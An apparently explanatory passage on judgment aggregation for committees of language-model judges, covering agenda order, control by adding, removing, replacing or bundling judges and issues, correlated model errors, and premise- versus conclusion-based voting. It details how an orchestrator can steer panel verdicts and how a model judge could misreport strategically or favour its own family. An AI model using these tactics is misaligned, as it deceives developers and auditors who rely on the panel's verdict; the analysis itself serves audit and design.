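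Even when the verdict depends on the order of decisions, a single member may be unable to change it, because wide majorities limit a member's power more than the orchestrator's. In the committee of nine where three members share each model's judgments, every majority is six to three. The orchestrator can still get any of the three verdicts by choosing the order, but it takes two members to reverse a vote. If the committee votes on a, b and c in that order, two members who share Model 3's judgments can stop the release by voting against b, which then fails by four votes to five.

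List also claims, in Theorem 6, that a member has no incentive to misreport at any profile where the order makes no difference, provided that extra support never hurts a proposition. The working paper's version of this claim is too strong. In the earlier profile where the models differ only in strictness, for example, the majority verdict {a, not-b, not-c} is consistent, so every order leads to it.

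Suppose, however, that the committee decides b, then c, then a, and that Model 3, which rejects everything, falsely reports that the change is safe. The committee now accepts b with the votes of Models 1 and 3 and rejects c with those of Models 2 and 3, so it must conclude that the change doesn't work. Model 3 gains if it mainly wants that conclusion on record. If Model 3 had voted honestly, the majority votes on a, b and c would have been consistent, and the order wouldn't have mattered.

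The guarantee does hold if the order makes no difference for any set of votes the members could create by misreporting. The procedure then gives the same results as separate votes on each issue, which no member can manipulate, by Theorem 1 of Dietrich and List. Dietrich and List's *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (2007) extends the analysis to sequential rules with different vote thresholds for different propositions, and finds path independence essentially equivalent to strategy-proofness. A designer who ensures that the orchestrator can't change the results by choosing the order, whatever the votes, therefore also removes the reason to lie, at least for members who want the committee to agree with them.

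### Reasons for fixing an order

Publishing one order for all cases stops an orchestrator from tailoring the order to each case, but it doesn't show that the order is good. In the release example, a fixed order always favours the same pattern of opinion. People usually defend a particular order by giving a reason why some decisions should bind others.

One defence is that reasons come before conclusions. List allows an order to represent logical or epistemic priority instead of time, so the committee first settles whatever it considers more fundamental. On the release agenda, this puts a and b before c. The order of a and b then doesn't matter, because neither answer constrains the other. But the defence assumes that the committee has already agreed on what counts as a premise, and that choice gave the orchestrator its power in the previous section.

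Another argument for premise-based voting is that it is more likely to reach the right conclusion, according to work based on Condorcet's jury theorem that Dietrich and List cite. The result assumes that each member is more often right than wrong on each premise, and that certain kinds of independence hold.

Suppose each of the release committee's three models judges each condition correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. Voting on the premises approves a good change 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a direct vote on the release. But voting on the premises also wrongly approves a change with exactly one fault 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for the direct vote. If every bad change has exactly one fault, voting on the premises gives more correct decisions only when more than one in five changes is good. Even then, a committee whose main job is to keep bad changes out may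 prefer the direct vote, because a wrong approval does it more harm than a wrong refusal.

Precedent is a different kind of reason for an order, because it gives earlier decisions priority over later ones. List thinks this is most plausible in legal and political settings where the law requires people to honour earlier decisions, where breaking a commitment would damage credibility, or where reversal is too expensive. In the example above, a government that has promised not to raise taxes has such a reason. A software team has one if it has told customers that a release is coming.

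These arguments depend on nobody having arranged the sequence to get a particular result, because someone who can choose which case reaches a committee first can also choose the precedent. They also depend on the earlier decision being sound, or at least on consistency with it being worth more than correcting it. A committee of models that has just voted on a has made no promise to anyone and can reopen the question with very little effort.

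It could then adopt what List calls priority to the present, which accepts the newest judgment and revises earlier ones to fit. With the order a, b, c, the release committee would accept a and b, then reject c. The refusal would stand, but somebody would have to decide whether to withdraw a or b.

Relevance, which the designer has to specify in Dietrich's approach, is a more general basis for choosing an order. Whether a change is safe is relevant to whether to release it, while the decision to refuse it is hardly evidence that it is unsafe. On this view, c should come last, and the orders that deduce a fault from a refusal are mistaken. But if a model's overall impression of a change is good evidence about a hidden fault, c is also relevant to b, and relevance no longer settles the order.

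### Agenda influence in human committees

The classic evidence that an agenda can control a group's decision comes from human committees. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) began with a large flying club to which both researchers belonged. The club was to meet once and choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Earlier discussions had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, over which members disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded from their research that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control the decision, though they did not know the limits of that range.

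*Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) describes such a procedure, in which a group narrows down many competing options and then chooses among the rest in a predetermined way. An option can lose under this procedure even if it would beat every rival in a one-on-one vote. For example, suppose five club members must choose among fleets X, Y and Z. Two rank them X, Y, Z; one ranks them Y, X, Z; and two rank them Z, Y, X. Y would beat either of the others one-on-one by three votes to two.

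The chair, who prefers X, first asks the members whether to adopt X or go on to a choice between Y and Z. The two members who like X best vote for it. The member who likes Y best fears ending up with Z, so she also votes for X, which wins by three to two. If she had known the others' rankings, she would have seen that Y would beat Z in the next round, and she would have voted to go on to it.

An agenda's influence may depend on whether members can talk to one another. According to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), Levine and Plott's experiments leave little doubt that an agenda eliminating options one at a time can strongly influence the final choice. The effect was clear in experiments that severely restricted communication among members, but the full range of circumstances in which it occurs was still unknown. Language-model judges that vote in separate calls are in a similar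 position, since they cannot warn one another that a question is designed to steer the result.

Chairs can also steer a committee by means other than the order of decisions. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, found in later experiments that a designer who controls subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules can move group decisions towards its own preferences while participants consider the procedure fair. Members' satisfaction with the procedure is therefore weak evidence that nobody has steered them. Fischbacher and Schudy, who study how reciprocity affects voting under a chair, observe that how much the chair can manipulate varies widely with the institution and the members' preferences.

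These experiments test preferences among options, whereas List's theorems concern judgments on connected propositions. The experiments support the general claim that people do not reliably recognize how an agenda affects the outcome, but they can't show how often a committee's judgments will be inconsistent enough for the order to matter.

### Sequential decisions by language models

An orchestrator of language models can know more than Plott and Levine did, because it can collect every model's votes on every issue at once and then compute the result of each order without another model call. With three issues there are six possible orders and with ten there are 3,628,800, but the orchestrator can work backwards from the verdict it wants instead of trying them all. An auditor who has the same votes can check whether the majority results are consistent. If they are, the order of the issues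 did not affect the verdict.

That check works only if the models' judgments stay the same throughout. In List's model, the agent's dispositions are fixed and the procedure enforces consistency from outside, as a program does when it derives c from a and b. Many agent systems instead put earlier decisions into the prompt and ask the models to continue from there. A model told that the committee has found the change safe may come to believe it, or may treat the finding as an instruction. The order of decisions then changes the votes themselves, as order can when agents speak in turn or a judge reads two answers one after the other.

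An experiment could separate the two effects by first collecting each model's judgments in independent calls and computing the verdict for every order. Differences among these verdicts would come from the order alone. A second run would use the same models and orders but show each model the earlier decisions before it votes. Any difference between the computed verdict and the second run's verdict for the same order, beyond the models' normal variation between calls, would come from changes in the models' reported judgments.

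## Adding, removing and grouping issues and judges

An orchestrator that cannot choose the questions or their order may still be able to choose who answers them. This is a form of control, in which an outsider changes the set of judges, the set of issues or the grouping of either, but leaves members' opinions as they are. The idea comes from research on elections, where a chair might add, remove or divide up candidates or voters. *Bribery and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, by Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, extended it to judges who decide connected questions.

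In exact control, the orchestrator wants the verdict to include every judgment on its list, which can be as short as "release it". In a weaker version, it only wants a verdict that disagrees with its list on fewer issues than the current verdict does. The table shows the main forms of control applied to the release committee. Under premise-based voting, the committee approves the change (c) because majorities find that it works (a) and is safe (b). A tie counts as a no.

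| Form of control | What the orchestrator may do | Example with the release committee |
|---|---|---|
| Adding judges | Bring in a limited number of judges from a pool | Two new models that think the change doesn't work block the release |
| Deleting judges | Remove a limited number of judges | Removing any one model leaves a tie on at least one condition and blocks the release |
| Replacing judges | Swap a limited number of judges for others from a pool | Swapping Model 3 for a model that agrees with Model 1 gives a, b and c majorities, so the release passes even on a direct vote |
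| Bundling judges | Divide the judges into groups that decide different issues | If Model 3 alone decides a, the release fails |
| Adding issues | Put more issues to the vote | Under the Kemeny rule, listing a and b twice leads to approval |
| Deleting issues | Take issues off the agenda | Under the Kemeny rule, dropping a leads to refusal |
| Bundling issues | Demand one answer to several issues | If each model accepts a package when it accepts at least half of it, a and b pass together by three votes to none |

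### Who sits on the panel

Courts and tribunals have long dealt with the first three forms. Parties to an international arbitration can choose several arbitrators instead of one, and may do so hoping to appoint someone sympathetic. In American jury trials, lawyers can remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason. A party that successfully challenges an arbitrator as biased gets a substitute. Baumeister and colleagues report that some parties use challenges to delay a defeat or to get rid of an arbitrator who is likely to rule against them. These powers also keep out people who really are biased. Similarly, an orchestrator takes the same action whether it drops a judge for malfunctioning or for disagreeing.

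A survey chapter, *Strategic Behavior in Judgment Aggregation*, illustrates adding judges with a corrupt chief judge. Three judges have voted on a bribery case in the same pattern as the release models, so premise-based voting finds the defendant guilty. The chief judge, who wants an acquittal, announces that three judges are not enough for such a delicate case and appoints two more, both of whom deny one of the two conditions for guilt. Her public reason is one that an honest chief judge might give. (By the chapter's own rule, a premise needs more than half of the votes, so one new judge would have been enough.)

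Control can work even when manipulation is impossible. For example, no member can manipulate separate majority votes on the premises, but adding judges can change the result. The number of changes the orchestrator needs depends on the margin. To undo a six-to-three majority, it must add three opponents, remove three supporters, or replace two supporters with opponents.

A panel of variable size also needs a quota, which can be a share of the judges or a fixed number of votes, as in a referendum that requires a set number of yes votes whatever the turnout. With a fixed number, extra judges can only help a proposition to pass. Suppose a finding of "safe" takes two yes votes, and each model wrongly calls an unsafe change safe 20% of the time, independently of the others. A panel of three models will pass the unsafe change 10% of the time, and a panel of nine will pass it 56% of the time. An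 orchestrator that keeps calling more models will eventually get two yes votes for the unsafe change.

An orchestrator can collect verdicts from ten candidate models and then appoint three of them to a panel, whereas human arbitrators do not usually announce their decisions before they are appointed. If only two of the ten models favour a release, a panel that includes both will approve it by two votes to one.

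### Different judges for different questions

Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues introduced control by bundling judges in *Computational Aspects of Manipulation and Control in Judgment Aggregation*. The premises are already sorted into groups, and the orchestrator decides which judges vote on each group. The committee then derives its conclusions from the combined results. They modelled this on the EU committees through which member states supervise the European Commission's detailed rules. Some of these committees cover so many subjects that they work through subcommittees, each voting only on its assigned issues.

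An example with six judges shows how large this effect can be. Judges 1 and 2 accept only that the change works, Judges 4 and 5 accept only that it is safe, and Judges 3 and 6 accept neither claim.

| | a: it works | b: it is safe | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | no | no |
| Judge 4 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 5 | no | yes | no |
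| Judge 6 | no | no | no |
| All six vote on everything | no, 4 to 2 | no, 4 to 2 | no |
| Judges 1–3 decide a, Judges 4–6 decide b | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, as derived |

The divided committee approves a release that every judge opposes. This is worse than the original release example, where a majority of the whole committee supported each condition, because here four of the six judges reject each one. Under premise-based voting, the full committee would have refused the release, so the approval is due entirely to the division.

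The orchestrator can assign three judges to a and the other three to b in 20 ways. The release passes in only two of them, where Judges 1 and 2 decide a with either Judge 3 or Judge 6. An orchestrator that drew the groups at random would get the release approved one time in ten, while one that knew the judges' opinions could get it approved every time. The effect grows with more conditions. With five conditions and a separate panel of three for each, a release can pass even though 13 of the 15 judges reject each condition.

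An orchestrator who divides the judges into groups can also assign a premise to the only judge who accepts it. Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues give an example in *Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Judgment Aggregation for Premise-Based Quota Rules*, where three judges vote on four premises and only the first judge accepts the second premise. If the orchestrator lets that judge decide the first two premises alone, the second one passes, and the verdict differs from what the orchestrator wants on one conclusion instead of three.

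An orchestrator that sends sub-questions to separate sub-panels of models uses the same structure, usually for good reasons. If six models each answer one of two questions, they make half as many calls as if each answered both. Specialists may also be better judges of their own subject. If three specialists are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 97% of the time, about as often as the majority of seven generalists who are each right 80% of the time and also make independent errors. The gain in accuracy disappears if the "specialists" are the same model under different prompts and do no better than a generalist.

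When each question has only one judge, as is nearly the case with Cloudflare's code reviewers, another judge is unlikely to catch a fault that the specialist misses.

Divided panels are also harder to audit. When every model votes on every issue, an auditor can recompute the verdict under other procedures. In the divided committee, nobody asked Judges 4, 5 and 6 whether the change works. The auditor sees two majorities in favour, and can't tell that the other judges would have reversed both without putting the missing questions to the judges.

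### Changing the list of issues

De Haan studies an orchestrator that adds or removes issues before the committee applies the Kemeny rule, which minimises total disagreement with the members. The orchestrator may have to keep some issues, for instance because dropping a politically sensitive one would cause controversy. The rule can return several tied verdicts, so de Haan distinguishes a cautious version of the problem, in which every tied verdict must contain the judgments the orchestrator wants, from a brave version, in which at least one must.

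In the release example, one of the three tied verdicts approves the release, so an orchestrator that wants approval succeeds in the brave sense but not the cautious one. It can break the tie in favor of approval by asking about each condition twice in different words, such as "it works" and "it does what the specification requires". If the two versions mean the same thing, consistent members give the same answer to both. Asking twice about the release itself has the opposite effect.

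| Verdict | Total disagreements on a, b and c | With a and b listed twice | With c listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's (release) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Model 2's (refuse) | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Model 3's (refuse) | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Reject everything (refuse) | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The rule counts issues, so repeating one gives it more weight. An orchestrator can do this by accident. For example, a rubric with six items on functionality and one on safety gives functionality more weight, even if its author only wanted to cover it thoroughly.

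Deleting an issue can also break the tie. If the committee no longer votes on whether the change works, the majority finds that it is safe and refuses the release. These judgments are compatible, because the change might not work, so the Kemeny rule adopts them. The corrupt chief judge also plans to delete an issue if the court uses the Kemeny rule. She would drop the question of whether the bribe was considerable, so that the remaining majority judgments are consistent and include acquittal.

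Under De Haan's definition, a judgment is part of the verdict only if its issue is on the agenda. If the orchestrator deletes c and the committee accepts a and b, the committee hasn't formally accepted the release, although a and b together entail it. Dietrich's analysis of agendas counts such implied judgments, which is more realistic for a pipeline that derives c automatically.

### One vote on several issues

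In *Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (2013), Alon, Falik and colleagues study a chair who groups unconnected issues into packages. Every judge votes on every package, and the result applies to every issue in it. They assume that a judge accepts a package when they support at least half of its issues, and that a tied vote counts as acceptance.

| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | All three together |
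|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | no | no | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Judge 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Judge 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

Suppose five judges vote on three issues. Two judges oppose all three, and each of the others opposes a different one. Every issue fails by three votes to two if the judges vote on it separately. The package still passes by three votes to two, because the two judges who oppose everything have only one vote each and the other three accept the issue they dislike for the sake of the rest. This is the Ostrogorski paradox. A package can pass only if at least half of the judges each support at least half of it, so it must fail if fewer than a quarter of all the individual judgments are favourable.

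Alon and colleagues then ask how often a chair can get every issue accepted. They assume that each judge agrees with the chair on each issue independently and with the same probability. The results change sharply when this probability crosses one half. Above one half, putting all the issues in one package almost always works when there are many issues or many judges. With 25 issues, five judges and a 60% chance of agreement, the chair would get about 17 issues accepted on average with separate votes, but a single package gets all 25 accepted about 97% of the time. Below one half, packaging almost never gets even one issue accepted, provided the number of judges is not tiny compared with the number of issues.

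When average support is exactly one half, separate votes would accept about half of the issues, and putting them all in one package is not reliable. Alon and colleagues show that the chair can still almost always get every issue accepted if there are enough issues. The chair groups issues with slightly below-average support in threes, and a few of these triples pass in the same way as the package in the table. The chair then puts all the other issues in one large package. Removing the less popular issues in the successful triples raises average support for the rest slightly above one half, which is enough to win over a majority of judges when there are many issues. Finding a successful grouping is computationally hard in the worst case, but this procedure is quick and nearly always works on random opinions.

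These results depend on how judges respond to packages. Suppose a developer puts 25 unrelated edits into one merge request. A model that weighs good edits against bad ones behaves like the judges above. If a model instead refuses the whole request because of one serious fault, bundling makes approval less likely. An orchestrator can influence which way a model judges by asking either whether the request is "an improvement overall" or whether it is "free of serious faults".

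It is also unrealistic to assume that language models form independent opinions, but packages can be unsafe even when the judges agree. If five judges all accept the first two edits and reject the third, the package passes unanimously, including the third edit.

Grouping issues saves effort, and without it committees would get little done. Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, in *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas*, compare the value of bundled votes with that of slower votes on each issue. They find that bundling generally benefits the group, even though members can no longer express a view on each issue. A bundle can still contain items most members oppose, because this finding is about the group's overall benefit.

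### Panels of similar models

Replacing a judge on an AI committee can be as simple as changing a model's name in a configuration file, but the new model may add very little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two collections of benchmark results to measure how often pairs of models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models, one of which also handles images, agreed 97% of the time on one of the benchmarks.

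Shared ancestry explains that pair, but not every pair. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 have no publicly stated connection. Yet they agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the benchmark. Across the study's three datasets, which included résumé ratings, the characteristics it considered explained between 34% and 62% of the variation in shared errors. Choosing models from different developers helps, but it does not guarantee a varied panel.

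More accurate models also tended to share more errors, especially when both members of a pair were accurate. An orchestrator that picks the top models from a leaderboard may therefore choose a panel whose members tend to make the same mistakes. Weaker judges aren't necessarily better, since a model can differ from the others just by being wrong more often.

Shared errors quickly reduce the value of extra votes. By a standard statistical formula, the average of n equally reliable judges is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, where r is the correlation between any two judges' errors. When r is 0.44, nine judges count as about two, which is roughly the estimate for the nine-model panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. At that correlation, the panel can never count as more than 1/r, or about 2.3, independent judges, however many the orchestrator adds.

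Adding near-copies of a judge can make a committee less accurate. Suppose three models make independent errors and are each right 80% of the time, so their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If the orchestrator adds two exact copies of Model 1, the three identical models always vote together and form a majority of the five, so the committee is right 80% of the time. If the copies instead repeat Model 1's vote 90% of the time, and otherwise judge independently with the same accuracy, the committee is right about 82% of the time. The formula above doesn't capture this loss because it assumes that all pairs of judges are equally similar.

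The same device lets an orchestrator control the verdict. If it adds two copies of Model 1 to the release committee, majorities accept a, b and c. With two copies of Model 2 instead, the committee finds the change unsafe, and with two of Model 3 it finds that the change doesn't work. In each case the committee adopts one member's whole judgment set, so its verdict is consistent and every voting procedure gives the same answer. The committee has a dictator, but the official result lists five judges and a majority for every finding. If the copies have different names, an auditor would need to compare their answers on many other cases to detect the duplication.

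How much a panel's composition matters varies with the task. The three models that screened papers for the Agents4Science conference used the scale very differently. Replacing GPT-5 with a second model as generous as Gemini would have raised the panel's average score from about 3.2 to 3.8, and replacing Gemini with a second model as strict as GPT-5 would have lowered it to about 2.5. These figures are calculated from the averages, and the organisers didn't run the alternative panels, but a shift of this size would change which papers reached a human expert. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, by contrast, exchanging one of the three Anthropic judges for another would have changed very few verdicts.

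Models can also share a preference. The best-known concern is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour output from itself or its own family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* examines this bias in judges that mark separate criteria. Such a preference would be more useful than a shared error to an orchestrator that wants a particular verdict, because the orchestrator knows which model wrote the work and can predict which way the judges will lean. Two judges from that model's family would be enough to decide every vote on a panel of three.

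A judge may give high marks to work from its own model family because the work is good. A fair test for favouritism compares the judge's marks with those that judges from other families, or human experts, give the same work. It makes this comparison both for work from the judge's own family and for work from elsewhere. A judge that is generous to everyone will show a gap in both comparisons, while a judge that favours its own family will show a larger gap for that family's work. Removing the author's name may not close that gap, because the judge could still prefer a style that resembles its own.

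## Agenda manipulation and legitimate question design

Every committee votes on a short list of questions that somebody has picked from a much longer one. McLean (2002) recounts in *William H. Riker and the Invention of Heresthetic(s)* that politicians draw the questions for decision from a "feasible set" of everything people talk about as possible subjects. For the release committee, that set might include whether the change slows the software down, whether its licence allows commercial use and whether anyone has documented it. The committee could vote on which of these to consider, but somebody would have to draft the options for that vote too. Whoever chooses the questions will therefore always influence the verdict, so that influence can't be what was wrong with the central bank chair replacing the question about prices with two others.

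The political scientist William Riker made this kind of influence a subject of its own, which he named heresthetics. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle (2001), in *William Harrison Riker*, define it as manipulating the structure of issues for political advantage. Unlike persuasion, it changes the choice people face rather than their opinions. Discover Society's *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) describes how policy-makers who have failed to persuade the public can still win by presenting an unpopular policy along a different dimension that draws on attitudes people already hold.

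Riker (1984), in *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, examines how the American Constitutional Convention of 1787 settled on a way to choose a president. The first plan gave the choice to the national legislature. The delegates adopted it three times and included it in the next-to-last draft. Its opponents, led by Pennsylvanians, feared that a president who needed the legislature for reappointment could not be independent of it, and they kept inventing alternatives. Some of the options formed a cycle, so majority opinion alone could not settle the matter. The delegates finally chose electors, with the House of Representatives deciding if no candidate had a majority of the electors.

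Riker treats this as political creativity, and it is hard to see why the delegates should have voted only on the plan that happened to come first. His term "manipulation" covers both good and bad uses of the same skill, so we need another way to tell them apart.

### What makes a choice of questions manipulative

Intent does not reliably separate agenda manipulation from legitimate question design. Dietrich leaves the chair's motive open. The chair may believe that inflation is coming, or he may want higher interest rates, which the bank will set only if the board concludes that there is a risk of inflation. The first motive is more respectable, but the agenda is the same and overrides the same two members. A verdict can also be distorted without anyone intending it, as with the rubric that had six items on functionality and one on safety.

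Another remark in Dietrich's paper suggests a sharper version of this test. He says that opportunities to manipulate will clearly lead to manipulation under many plausible assumptions about the setter, such as that his preferences over outcomes don't depend at all on the votes or the voters' information. A chair who wants the truth would change his mind if the members had good evidence against his view, but a chair who wants higher rates would not.

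Concealment alone is a poor test of manipulation. The chair hid his reasons, but every member could read the new agenda. Honest evaluators also hide things, such as authors' names and other judges' votes. What the setter conceals from people who rely on the verdict matters more. Suppose an orchestrator learns in a trial run that the panel opposes the release (c), and then asks only whether the change works (a) and is safe (b). A developer who hears that "the committee approved the change" is misled, even though both votes took place. Disclosure helps only if somebody can respond to it. Delegates who disliked a proposal in 1787 could make another one, but a model that answers one question in a separate call cannot.

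A third possibility is to object whenever the verdict reverses what the members would have said if asked directly. This would condemn a dean who always asks the faculty to vote separately on teaching and research, and grants tenure if both votes succeed. Her procedure can produce a decision that most of the faculty oppose, but she did not design it with any particular candidate in mind. Its verdict can also be more likely to be right than that of a direct vote, as the calculation below shows.

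Checking for departures from a rule set beforehand catches the orchestrator that drops c after the trial run, and it is easier than checking anyone's motives. But whoever writes the rule may know the panel's habits and slant the list from the start. Some departures are also justified. If a reviewer discovers halfway through that a change exposes customers' data, the orchestrator should add a question about it, even if the original list did not include one.

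A more promising test seems to be whether the setter would have chosen the same questions if it had expected the opposite answers. The chair fails this test, because he would have kept the question about prices if a majority had expected them to rise. The dean passes, and so does the orchestrator that adds the question about customers' data, because its reason comes from the change under review and not from how the judges are leaning. An orchestrator may also let the votes affect its questions, for instance by asking for more detail whenever the judges are split, provided it would ask for the same detail whichever side was ahead. One can run this test directly on a program by giving it trial votes, then the same votes reversed, and comparing the lists of questions it produces.

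The test checks for bias towards a verdict, but an impartial setter can still choose bad questions. The lopsided rubric, for example, passes the test. A setter therefore also needs some reason to believe that its questions will lead to correct verdicts.

### Nine judges and two conditions

A committee can be more accurate when it votes on a question's premises instead of the question itself. Suppose nine judges assess whether a change works and whether it is safe. Each is right about each condition with probability 0.7, independently of the other judges and of its own answer on the other condition. Under conclusion-based voting, each judge votes to release the change only if it accepts both conditions.

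| The change | Chance of release, premise-based | Chance of release, conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is safe | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Meets exactly one condition | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Meets neither | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

A majority of nine such judges is right about a single condition with probability 0.901. If both conditions hold, premise-based voting releases the change when both majorities are right, which happens with probability 0.901 × 0.901, or 0.81. In a direct vote, a judge supports the release only if it is right about both conditions, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Because this is just below one half, a majority of nine supports the release with probability 0.48.

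If the change works but is unsafe, premise-based voting releases it when the majority is right about a and wrong about b, which has probability 0.901 × 0.099, or 0.09. A single judge makes both of these judgments with probability 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and the probability that five or more of the nine judges do so is only 0.02.

The difference arises because premise-based voting pools the judges' opinions on each condition, letting errors cancel out, before it combines the conditions. A judge that is wrong about a can therefore still cast a correct vote on b, whereas in a direct vote one mistake is enough to make a judge oppose a good change.

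Adding judges widens the gap. With 101 judges, premise-based voting almost always releases a good change, while the direct vote does so only 42% of the time, because each judge is still slightly more likely to say no than yes. According to *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*, premise-based voting approaches certainty as the group grows under the usual assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, but conclusion-based voting needs an additional condition. Here, each judge must be right about each premise more than about 71% of the time (the square root of one half). All these figures assume independent errors, so they are less reliable for language models, whose errors are correlated.

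Which procedure is more accurate overall depends on how many changes are good. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, premise-based voting gives the right decision in 91% of cases and the direct vote in 86%. The two procedures disagree in about 12% of cases, and premise-based voting is right in 71% of those. A rule against reversing the members' direct answer would therefore make this committee less accurate. But if each condition holds less than about 31% of the time, the direct vote is more accurate, because most changes are bad and the direct vote is better at rejecting them.

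If good changes and changes with exactly one fault are equally common, premise-based voting is preferable unless a wrong release is more than about five times as bad as a wrong refusal. A wrong release may well be that much worse when the change is to a payment system. An orchestrator could defend either list of questions by picking convenient estimates of how common each kind of change is and how bad each error is, so the estimates should come from past cases and be set before the vote.

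### Right for the right reasons

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, find that premise-based voting is always better than conclusion-based voting when the aim is to reach the truth for the right reasons. When the reasons don't matter, premise-based voting is usually better, but conclusion-based voting is more reliable in some cases.

Suppose the nine judges review a change that works but is unsafe. The direct vote correctly refuses it 98% of the time, but some of the judges who vote no believe that the change is safe and doesn't work. A majority is right about both conditions only 48% of the time. Under premise-based voting, the committee is right about both 81% of the time. It reaches the correct decision less often, 91% of the time, but is more likely to tell the developer which fault to fix.

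In *Democracy and Argument*, a shorter version of their paper, Bovens and Rabinowicz identify the circumstances that favour conclusion-based voting: a small committee, less competent members and a standard that few candidates meet. All three give it more opportunities to be right for the wrong reasons. For example, a voter who wrongly criticises a candidate's teaching and overlooks her poor research still votes correctly to deny her tenure. This can't happen when the candidate meets the standard, because a voter has to accept both her teaching and her research to vote yes.

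Whether reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons counts against a procedure is partly a philosophical question. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that on one classical view knowledge requires the right reasons, which favours premise-based voting. Reliabilists hold that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable method, so they have grounds to prefer the direct vote when it is more reliable. A team that uses the committee only to pass or block code has less reason to care about the judges' reasons than a team that uses their findings to repair it.

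### Which premises

The accuracy argument does not support every way of splitting up a question. In the release example, the orchestrator could ask whether the change works and whether a and b have the same answer, which is logically equivalent to asking about a and b. But each of the nine judges is right about sameness only if it is right about both conditions or wrong about both, which has probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, so the majority is right with probability 0.69. Since the committee releases a good change only if it gets this question right, it releases at most 69% of good changes, compared with 81% when it votes on a and b.

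This gives a designer a reason beyond logic to prefer one of two equivalent lists, namely that the judges answer its questions more reliably. The designer needs evidence of that reliability, such as the judges' record on past changes whose faults later became known. The calculation also assumes that judges work out c from a and b, so it would not hold for a model that judges a change as a whole better than it judges the parts.

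A designer with a good reason to have the committee vote on premises still has to decide how far to break them down. Bovens and Rabinowicz call premise-based voting unstable because the result can depend on this choice. Suppose a change counts as safe if it has passed a proper security audit or if the team can undo it within minutes. Model 1 accepts only the first condition, Model 2 accepts only the second, and Model 3 accepts neither. Under majority voting, the change counts as safe if the models vote on safety as a single premise, but not if they vote on each condition separately.

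| | Proper audit | Easy to undo | Safe (at least one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Model 3 | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | yes |

The committee finds the change safe if it votes on safety, and unsafe if it votes on the two grounds for safety. Both are premise-based procedures, and a dean or an engineer could sincerely recommend either. The result of a direct vote on the final decision does not depend on the choice of premises.

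### Judges that vote strategically

Bovens and Rabinowicz assume that members report their opinions honestly. De Clippel and Eliaz found that premise-based voting is at least as good as the direct vote when members instead vote strategically but all want the correct decision.

This does not depend on how the premises bear on the decision. De Clippel and Eliaz give the example of a country that should expand its army if it faces a threat from the north or the south, but not if it faces neither or both, perhaps because even a larger army could not defend it against a coordinated attack.

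They also show that with strategic voting, a direct vote is almost always nearly certain to be correct in large groups, unlike with honest voting in the example above. Suppose each of 101 judges votes for the release whenever it accepts both conditions, and a quarter of the time when it accepts exactly one. The committee then releases about 97% of good changes instead of 42%, and only about one in a thousand changes that meet just one condition. This policy is not honest voting, but it offsets the judges' tendency to reject good changes. If each condition holds half the time, the same policy would reduce the accuracy of a nine-judge committee from 86% to 84%, so judges need to know the size of the committee to use it well.

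Premise-based voting can give the same verdict as a direct vote, because members who want a yes can all submit the same combination of premises that leads to one, while the rest all submit a combination that leads to a no. The verdict is then as accurate as the direct vote, but the recorded findings may not match any member's opinion, so the argument that premise-based voting reaches correct verdicts for the right reasons no longer applies.

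### Collective reasons or agreement on outcomes

Philip Pettit, who wants groups to reason collectively, supports voting on premises for more than its accuracy. Citizens should be able to contest a public decision by questioning the reasons for it, and Bovens and Rabinowicz explain that premise-based voting makes this easier because it puts the premises on record. A developer can answer the objection if she knows her change failed on safety, but not if she is told only that it was refused. A direct vote also hides members who ignore the official criteria. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention faculty who consider only research or add private concerns, and a model could similarly vote against a release because of its coding style.

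The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends "incompletely theorized" decisions, which Dietrich and List describe as settling what to do while leaving the reasons private. People who will never agree on reasons can often agree on an action. Models 2 and 3 oppose the release for different reasons, and on this view their agreement is enough to decide the matter. Premise-based voting overrules their shared conclusion because they disagree about the reasons.

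Sunstein's side also has an advantage on agenda control. If the committee votes only on the release, nobody has to choose the premises or decide how far to break them down, so the setter has fewer ways to steer the result. Pettit's side can reply that the setter still chooses the one question, and that without recorded reasons it is harder for others to tell whether that question was the right one.

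## Does computational hardness protect a committee?

A procedure can allow a member to gain by lying even if no one can find a lie that works. In the release example, Model 3 has only one lie to consider, reporting that the change is unsafe. But if a committee votes on fifty conditions and derives thirty conclusions from them, a false answer that wins a member one conclusion may lose it two others, and the member may have no quick way to find a combination of false answers that helps.

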